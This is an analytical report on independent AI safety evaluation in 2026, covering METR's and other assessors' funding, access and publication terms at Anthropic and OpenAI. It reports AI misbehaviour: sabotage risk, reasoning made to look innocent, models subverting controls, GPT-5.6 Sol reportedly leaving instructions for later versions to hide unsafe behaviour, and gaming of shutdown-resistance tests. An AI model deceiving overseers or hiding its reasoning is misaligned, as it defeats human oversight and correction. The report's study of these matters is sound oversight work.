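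Only a few organisations have the skilled people to examine a frontier model in depth, whereas the Gujarat experiment could draw on dozens of certified firms. If three are qualified and one has just worked for a rival, random assignment has only two to choose from. Fortune (2026) published the argument that a law requiring outside verification would create a market for it and so draw engineers and auditors into the field. That seems plausible over several years, but it doesn't help with the models companies are training now.

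For now, many evaluators will come from the companies they examine. They may hold shares they can't yet sell, or hope to return to a better-paid job. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* reports that METR employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that David Sacks has publicly criticized its links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. An evaluation organization can reduce these financial conflicts by keeping staff off evaluations of companies they have a stake in. It can do less about friendship or shared opinions, so it helps to have several evaluators with different backgrounds.

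The common fund could fall under the companies' influence. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, should convene the founding members and provide the initial money. An independent administrator would keep the companies out of individual appointments, but would know that a large contributor could leave after a harsh report. Koivula and Tlaie want sanctions for companies that retaliate against evaluators, but sanctions are hard to impose on a member that is free to leave. It would help to fix contributions several years in advance and to let governments or foundations supply part of the money, so that no single company's departure could close the fund.

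Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, raises a different objection. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardized claims about this risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. She therefore wants the evidence to be public. This would partly replace the re-checks that were possible in Gujarat, because anyone competent could examine the reasoning behind a verdict. But some of the evidence will be secret for good reasons, and readers will still need an evaluator whose judgement they can trust to assess that part.

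### How evaluators are financed

Philanthropy now pays for much of the work. METR received about $17 million through a single donors' initiative in 2024 (*New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). It sought around $5 million for each of three lines of work in 2026 (*November 2025 progress report*, 2025), and by August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Other safety groups have also grown. FAR.AI, which does safety research, received commitments from several foundations in 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026).

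METR takes no money from AI companies and accepts no donations from employees of frontier developers. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had earlier written in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. The stricter rule removes an obvious source of doubt about METR's independence, and its recent fundraising suggests that it can afford to forgo those donations.

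Apollo Research takes almost the opposite position on payment. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, and it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay the market rate. It refuses work where the fee depends on the outcome, and it takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. It also removes staff from evaluations of organisations in which they have a financial interest.

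Apollo's rules would stop a developer from paying directly for a good result, but evaluators would still hope to be hired again, which is the problem the ratings studies point to. Apollo is right that a field funded by donations may not grow fast enough. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, similarly said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need a viable business model. Koivula and Tlaie see their fund as a way to give evaluators a steady income without direct payments from the companies they examine.

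Donors can bias an evaluator too. Some of METR's supporters have links to effective altruism, and a donor who fears an AI catastrophe may be more impressed by alarming findings than by reassuring ones. But METR's funders are fairly varied, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute, and no AI company can cut off that money after a critical report. A slight bias towards alarm is probably less dangerous than a bias towards approval when judging whether a model is safe to release, although it could delay the developer unnecessarily.

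### Free access and computing credits

Even an evaluator that takes no money from developers may receive something valuable from them. METR uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers for evaluations, research and engineering. Companies charge for use of their models by the token, so these tokens amount to free computing.

Free use of a model to test that model is hard to object to, because it is like the access a factory has to give an inspector. Free tokens for METR's general research and engineering are closer to a subsidy, because METR would otherwise have to buy them or do less. The dependence is probably modest for an organisation with $71 million in new commitments, but outsiders can't judge it without knowing what the tokens are worth. Each year, METR could publish the value, at list prices, of the tokens it receives from each company. A common fund could also buy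 the tokens, so that no developer would be doing METR a favour.

Access to unreleased models is harder to replace because money cannot buy it from an unwilling developer. METR lists three evaluations of Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, as having had no company involvement, which was possible because both developers had published their model weights. It lists its evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships. Even if METR accepted no free tokens, it would still need these companies' cooperation to examine their next models before release.

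A developer could make an evaluator less dependent on it by promising access for a fixed period, say two years, and agreeing to publish its reasons if it ended access early. It could still withdraw, but the public would know and could see how soon the withdrawal followed the evaluator's last report.

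## METR inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for AI developers to slow down. The first step in his plan, which Anthropic could take alone, was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. He said they should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Reuters reports that OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have "editorial independence".

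Turning those phrases into terms took about a month of bargaining. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators. Reuters also saw a contract of a kind developers already used, which can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are normal in business, but most of what is worth reporting in a safety evaluation comes from confidential information, so the clause can give the developer a veto over publication.

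Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it said, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while those firms learned how its models operate. The terms it announced a few days later make the same distinction, which supports its account, although they don't show what it had asked for on 5 October.

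The evaluators had been pressing for more. In September more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR published its own proposals the day before Anthropic's announcement. METR also had bargaining power because it didn't need Anthropic's money and few other organisations could do the work. A less established evaluator might well have had to accept the earlier terms.

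### The terms of 15 October

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. People in the field call this employee-level access. Anthropic's staff may share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

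Three kinds of information remain off limits to the evaluators: customer data, legally privileged material and the models' internal design, or architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other developers. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, if the question is important enough. The six evaluators also work separately from the rest of METR, so even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see what they are doing. METR was used to such arrangements because it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and silos the most restricted level internally.

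These exclusions are understandable, but two of them could limit what METR can check. After an accident, a company's lawyers often direct the internal inquiry, and some of the resulting documents may be privileged. METR is also investigating Anthropic's agent incidents, so it could be denied a useful document for that reason. Access to details of a model's architecture can matter too. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic to confirm that its model did no substantial reasoning between the words it wrote, where nobody could read it. An evaluator who can't see how a model is built has to take the company's word on that.

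The publication terms are much better than those Reuters had described. METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. METR told Reuters that its report would also describe the limits on its scope and access.

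A lot depends on how narrow the categories are. Anthropic cites training and computing power as examples of commercially sensitive information, and an evaluator could hardly explain how fast a company's models are improving without mentioning either. Reuters' account of the terms also includes no minimum period of access that would protect METR from being cut off after a harsh report.

### Three tiers, and who is in them

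METR's terms are the best that Anthropic offers. The company is setting up three tiers of outside evaluation, which CNA describes.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; the evaluator can publicly dispute redactions | None named |
| Third | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to the second tier | METR |

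SecureBio published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report. According to a security blog's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in the report that its automated filters had a gap for eleven months, and raised its risk rating for the less novel of these weapons as a result. SecureBio may therefore have criticisms to make, but the first-tier terms allow Anthropic to stop it from publishing them. If the review is favourable, readers won't know whether Anthropic would have approved a critical one.

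Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after this review. Starting an unfamiliar evaluator on a small task is a sensible way to see whether it can keep secrets. But protecting secrets doesn't require a right to approve the whole text, since the second tier protects them through redactions alone. An evaluator hoping for more access and freedom also has a reason to be agreeable in the meantime.

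Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads Accenture's work as an embedded evaluator. The work will cover evaluating models, attacking them to find faults, and testing whether they behave as intended. Anthropic has not publicly assigned Faculty to a tier, but it said its partnerships other than METR's are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation, and the two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025, as Tom's Guide reports. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A Faculty researcher who found a serious fault in one of Anthropic's models would therefore be reporting on her employer's customer and business partner. She might report it anyway, and her managers might support her, but if they didn't, someone reading a mild report couldn't tell.

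Anthropic's closest response has been to acknowledge that the field has no settled standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding. It is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical because evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Neither statement addresses the joint business. Accenture is large enough to meet Anthropic's requirement of financial independence but still has a lot of business to lose.

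There is still a reasonable case for using Faculty, because the nonprofits are small and a large consultancy can probably hire and train people faster. Faculty could be useful for routine testing, where a second evaluator can repeat the work, but it would be a poor choice as the only judge of whether a model is safe to release.

### What METR's reviews found

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year before the six arrived. The first report covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low. It gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal team, samples of test data and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy.

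METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the review process in unusual detail. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report. METR doesn't suggest that the first answer was dishonest. An internal reviewer could have asked the same question, but apparently nobody had pursued it far enough.

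METR also wanted to check the company's answers by privately interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them. By publication, METR had managed to interview one person, whose account didn't substantially contradict the company's. The method is good, but one interview is a very small sample.

METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue harmful aims with almost no deliberation, and so without writing down any reasoning that would reveal them. METR thought this unlikely in a model with such limited abilities. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant and 17 minor problems with Anthropic's report. The published version listed three and nine, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. Anthropic made small redactions, covering matters such as how it filters training data,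 which METR found reasonable. Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication but changed nothing.

The second review, in March 2026, covered a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) again saw an unredacted version and found that the report generally presented the evidence clearly.

In May METR was much more critical. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR published two versions of its review, one of the report as first received and one that took account of changes Anthropic was expected to make. Even in the updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

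METR recommends that readers use the original version, a sensible practice that other evaluators could copy. A company deserves some credit for revising its argument after criticism, but readers who see only the revised version can't tell how well the company reasons when nobody outside is checking.

Anthropic published its next risk report in August. The 186-page report raised the risk rating from "very low" to "low" for misalignment in high-stakes settings, where models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend could do great damage. thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review. METR still reviewed two sections of the report.

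Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work relatively lightweight. They read only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they had started under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

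### Checking the company's argument, or making a new one

All these reviews started from a case that Anthropic had written. A reviewer of such a case can find missing evidence and bad reasoning, as METR did in May, though these flaws don't prove the conclusion false. Readers of the May review learned that Anthropic had not shown the risk to be very low, but not how high it was. Anthropic also chooses which dangers its report covers and which evidence it collects, so a reviewer may never come across a problem that the company hasn't thought of.

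An evaluator that builds its own case decides what to ask, collects the data and reaches an estimate that may be independent of the company's. This takes more time and access. METR had tried it in its Frontier Risk Report on four companies. According to METR's posts, republished in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing else important to its conclusions.

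On the same day in November 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's August argument about automated research and published its own assessment.

### How fast is Anthropic's research accelerating?

If AI greatly speeds up AI development, dangerous abilities could arrive before safeguards are ready. From 12 August to 29 October, METR tried to measure how much AI was speeding up this work at Anthropic. It had test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, staff surveys, internal documents and about 15 interviews. The interviews had a wide scope, agreed in advance, that excluded particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic also refused to provide information in a few cases. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary at length ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors).

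METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an Anthropic index that combines many test scores. On this index, Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The unreleased models are important evidence because an observer who saw only the public ones could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate.

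METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration by October, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Those figures come from informal polls and interviews, and METR warned that such reports are hard to interpret. If staff really were 12 times as productive, it would be odd for progress only to double, unless something else, such as waiting for experiments, was holding it back.

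METR also saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It was cautious about this finding because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information. This is good evidence that access is valuable, since an evaluator who had stopped earlier might have published a different answer in good faith.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists several reasons the estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index concentrates on tasks whose answers a tester can verify, and Anthropic's progress in earlier years may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison. On the other hand, the index has sometimes understated growth in models' real-world capabilities.

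### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

In August Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees for the models the company had on 15 July, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Based on her reading of her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's policy, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold of "dramatic acceleration".

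Anthropic said in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This could still be consistent with METR's finding. If the pace was 1 before October 2025 and is 2 now, and AI explains at least half of the increase, the pace without that extra help would be at most 1.5. AI would then be multiplying the pace by at least 1.33 (2 divided by 1.5), and would be doubling it only if it explained the whole increase. METR's figures are also for October, and three months is a long time if progress is accelerating.

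Where the truth lies in this range matters because Anthropic's promises to delay apply only to models that could compress two years of earlier progress into one. METR estimates that Anthropic has made roughly two years of historical progress in the past year. The two statements use different baselines, and METR's covers only well-specified tasks, so they don't settle whether the promises now apply. But they are close enough to make the question urgent, and Anthropic itself answers it. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who leads much of its safety work, responded that the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its policy.

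### What Anthropic removed

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR publish its broadest conclusions freely but redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including its analysis of the bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal. It also acknowledged that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit the evidence together. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

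ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces McCandlish's defence. He wrote that METR had complete independence to form its conclusions, many of which matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and might provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risk that concerned METR.

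The second argument is serious. A detailed account of how AI speeds up research would probably help a rival a great deal, and safety gains little if careless developers catch up sooner. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead while it prepares to sell shares to the public, and an outsider can't tell which passages Anthropic removed for safety and which for commercial reasons. METR could help by saying which redactions it thinks were justified, as it did in 2025 and as the October terms allow.

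Those terms did not govern the November assessment. McCandlish wrote that work on the assessment began well before the embedded evaluators' work and is separate from it. The table compares the terms of METR's work involving Anthropic's confidential information.

| METR's work | Anthropic's power over the text | How Anthropic used it |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage review, October 2025 | Review before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement | No changes |
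| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Approval of which non-public evidence METR disclosed | Nothing else important withheld, except where noted |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Veto, and redaction of any part | No redactions; minor changes of wording |
| Research assessment, November 2026 | Redaction of any non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence removed |
| Embedded team, announced October 2026 | Redaction in narrow categories; no veto | No report from the team by 5 November |

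Anthropic's broad powers over the first three texts did little harm. It first used them heavily when METR held much more valuable information. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding a bad result, since it let METR publish a conclusion that is awkward for a company whose chief executive is calling for a slowdown. But the pattern means that a company's restraint over a lightweight review is poor evidence of how it will treat a deep one. The embedded team's first major report will be a better test of the October terms.

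### Six people and the comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares the arrangement with banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks to catch risks before they harm the public, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs used the same comparison to criticize the arrangement. He told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with what they have to read, and thinks the test is whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable. In the same article, John Strand, who owns another security firm, welcomed the arrangement as exactly the oversight people had been asking for.

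The November assessment supports part of Krell's objection. METR needed eleven weeks and a lot of help from two Anthropic researchers to answer essentially one question, and was still unsure about the bottlenecks. At that rate, a team of six could examine only a few subjects in depth each year, so a general statement from them that Anthropic is safe would deserve little weight.

A small team can be useful without reading everything. Like the surprise re-checks in Gujarat, unannounced questions from the six could influence even teams they never visit. The six can also learn from employees who come to them. Someone worried about a skipped test can now tell a person in the same building who is outside the chain of command, and Anthropic has said employees may speak to the evaluators much as they would to a colleague. This would be less likely to work if managers could see who had talked to the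 evaluators.

Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Another evaluator can't easily repeat an assessment that rests on redacted evidence, so giving a second team the same access would help more than adding a few people to METR's team.

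The larger difference from banking is that bank examiners have legal power. A bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't send them away. The examiners can demand its records, and their agencies can fine it or order it to stop an unsafe practice. METR is at Anthropic by invitation and can't order the company to do anything. If Anthropic refused it a document, METR could do little more than say so publicly.

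Bank examiners mostly keep their findings about a particular bank confidential, but they can act on those findings themselves. METR can influence Anthropic only through what customers, investors and lawmakers do after reading its reports, so heavy redaction weakens it far more than secrecy weakens a bank examiner. Thezvi praised Anthropic for allowing the November investigation but wanted Congress to see the full report, and backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. A subpoena would let lawmakers read the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's rivals, if Congress kept it confidential.

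## OpenAI's four assessors and the three dismissals

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match it. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report on Boise State Public Radio's site, quotes Altman promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. OpenAI then spent nine weeks turning the promise into principles and contracts.

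Altman's phrase had no agreed definition. OpenAI's researchers presumably can't open every file, so the phrase can hardly have meant access to everything. But an ordinary employee can usually read the company's internal messages, look things up without first explaining why, and ask a colleague what happened to last month's test. An evaluator with those freedoms can come across problems that nobody thought to mention.

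### The principles of 22 September

Ten days after the promise, OpenAI published a document on what it wants from outside assessors, its word for evaluators. Its author, Lama Ahmad, leads the company's work with outside safety experts. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains two terms that the rest of the document relies on. A safety claim is a specific statement about a model that can be tested with evidence, and it should name the risks and conditions it covers. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity, such as a training run. It must also state its uncertainties and any remaining risk.

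For example, suppose OpenAI claimed that its monitoring software catches at least 95 per cent of attempts by AI agents to reach the open internet during training. An assessor could test this by staging 200 attempts and counting how many the software caught, but that wouldn't show whether agents had found some other way to cause trouble.

OpenAI named four areas of work for assessors:

- **Safety cases.** Assessors ask whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception or evading restrictions.
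- **Safeguards.** Assessors try to defeat them, with partial knowledge of how they work.
- **Dangerous abilities.** These include help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack, and AI systems improving themselves.
- **Incidents.** Assessors investigate serious cases in which a model acted against its developers' intentions.

This is a good list, and an honest answer to the question about training would be especially valuable. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* summarises the principles that go with it. The company and the assessor agree on a clearly defined task. Access is proportionate to that task and stays within legal, security and intellectual property limits. Assessors should be competent and independent, use transparent methods, and protect confidential information when they publish.

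The rule on access narrowed Altman's promise. An employee has access because of her job, whereas proportionate access covers what assessors need to answer an agreed question. This works well for checking claims that OpenAI has already written down, but less well for finding dangers that no written claim covers, although Ahmad wrote that access should let assessors "identify risks we may have missed". The change came before the White House Accord and the October dismissals, so neither can explain it.

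### Three dismissals in October

On 1 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers. They were Tomek Korbak, who worked on safety, and Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on alignment. OpenAI told AFP that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, adds that OpenAI accused them of passing material to an outside AI safety organisation.

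A week later the three gave their own accounts. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the July Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he wrote that OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. He said that OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believed OpenAI had really dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

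Researchers call that ability monitorability. It depends largely on the reasoning that models write out before they act. If training makes that reasoning unreadable or misleading, the company loses one of its best ways to catch a model working against it.

Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve monitorability. The three researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

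OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said its investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also said it forgives good-faith mistakes and generally keeps individual employment matters private.

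Both sides connect the dismissals with contacts outside the company, and the letter implies that Balesni shared some material. The two sides disagree about whether that material was still sensitive after his edits, whether he and the others broke a rule, and whether OpenAI would have overlooked the same conduct in less troublesome employees. The public doesn't know what information was involved or which organisation received it. OpenAI has not described the additional breach, so nobody outside the company can assess it.

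The evidence about motive is mixed. All three had criticised the industry or the company on X in September without apparent punishment. On 11 September Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy to be allowed to say so. This counts somewhat against the idea that OpenAI punished public criticism. But Korbak's complaint is mainly about warnings he gave inside the company, and he lost his job about three weeks after that post. Companies normally say little in public about a dismissal for privacy reasons, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI would have refused to tell Korbak himself what he had done wrong, if his account is accurate.

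The effect of the dismissals on the remaining staff may matter more to an evaluator than who is right. Evaluators rely on employees to tell them what the documents leave out. If employees think talking too freely could get them fired, they will probably answer only what they are asked. The evaluator might never notice that anything was missing, because the answers would be accurate.

This could happen even if OpenAI had excellent grounds for all three dismissals, because employees who don't know what the three did can't tell which conversations are safe. Wang said the message to staff was that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". OpenAI has a legitimate interest in preventing leaks, and a company that can't trust its staff with secrets will show evaluators less. Clear written rules on what employees may tell evaluators would help prevent leaks and let staff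 know which conversations are safe.

Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. In its reply, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with assessors and remained committed to embedding them.

### The agreements of 16 November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. According to the announcement, as quoted by thezvi, the assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needed. OpenAI has said assessors may publish after it redacts confidential information. The table sets out the main terms.

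| Assessor | Question | Access | Length | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | Relevant code, data and training records; selected unreleased models; approved staff | Six people for four months | Not established | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Does the model in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run misbehave in ways that OpenAI missed? How well does OpenAI's monitoring work? | Saved versions of the model; records of its behaviour in training and tests; monitoring records | Not established | None, under METR's own rules | Findings, after redaction |
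| Transluce | What do OpenAI's own alignment tests miss? | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Not established | Not established | Findings, after redaction |
| Goodfire | What can a model's inner workings reveal about faults in training? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Not established | Not established | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

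Apollo's task is the most precisely defined. It will examine four claims:

1. Training did not reward subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the controls on itself or its successors.
2. Strong tests and attacks do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff used them internally.
4. If a model did attempt it, its reasoning would give it away.

One reason to ask is that OpenAI has reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The fourth claim is also close to what Korbak said he had been warning about, so Apollo may be able to test part of his concern without taking a side on his dismissal.

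Apollo could not do most of this with a finished model alone. To check the claim about training, it needs to see the model's actions, its written reasoning and the rewards it received. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites a similar argument from John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety group. A model may do well on a test of shutdown resistance because its developer trained it to pass, and only the training records would show this. OpenAI is giving Apollo the relevant records, which is a real improvement on testing shortly before release.

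METR will examine the largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. METR would set its own priorities and choose its own experiments, so it would have more freedom than Apollo to decide what to investigate. Starting with the largest run is sensible because it probably produces the most capable model, but the assessment won't reveal much about problems in other runs. As Mother Jones points out, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October.

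OpenAI's agreement with METR is also tentative. OpenAI wrote that it "intends" to conduct the two assessments and has "preliminarily agreed" to the one on monitoring. This partly supports Korbak's fear of a retreat from METR. However, companies often narrow an outsider's proposal for ordinary reasons such as cost, and nothing published links the scope to the dismissals.

Transluce's work could affect how much anyone should trust OpenAI's other safety results. If OpenAI's alignment tests overlook a kind of deception, a model can pass all of them and still deceive people in that way. But Transluce is allowed to use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved, so OpenAI influences which gaps Transluce can find.

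Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training runs and fix unwanted behaviour, and their findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff. Thezvi welcomes the extra help but thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a firm that OpenAI might still want to buy has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

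The first phase leaves out much of the September list. It concentrates on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. None of the four assessors is assigned to investigate incidents, where frank conversations with staff would probably matter most. The work is also split by expertise, so no assessor sees all of it. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests miss a certain trick, and METR saw the model using a similar one in the training run, they would learn much more by sharing their findings. It is unclear whether their confidentiality terms allow this.

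### How the rules work in practice

Apollo's access covers agreed claims, particular models and set periods. If it finds a sign of trouble in a model outside the agreement, it has to ask for more access. OpenAI can refuse information because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", but it has agreed not to withhold something just because it is unfavourable. The promise is worthwhile but hard to enforce, because Apollo can't easily judge OpenAI's reason for withholding a document Apollo has never seen. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of an assessor's team, which would let it keep out a known critic.

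**Approved staff.** OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, and Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's researchers, the researchers must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The list helps approved employees show that the company allowed them to talk. But being on it may not reassure everyone, because Korbak was OpenAI's main contact for METR and says he lost his job over how he communicated with it.

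An **attestation** is a formal statement by OpenAI confirming something an assessor learned informally from its staff. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. This prevents Apollo from publishing gossip or an honest mistake as fact. An attestation can also be more useful to readers than an anonymous quotation, because OpenAI would have to answer for a false attestation.

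OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to check them. METR's November assessment of Anthropic, for example, kept its conclusions but lost most of its strongest evidence to redaction.

Under the September principles, a developer gets time to fix faults before an assessor publishes them. Security researchers commonly give software companies similar notice, because attackers can exploit a flaw that is published before it is fixed. This is a strong reason to delay publishing a method of getting past a model's safeguards, but a much weaker reason to delay a finding that OpenAI's training rewarded deception. Such a finding is of little use to an attacker but matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to trust the next model. A fixed deadline would stop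 developers from using repairs as an excuse to delay bad news until after a release, but it is not established whether the agreements contain one.

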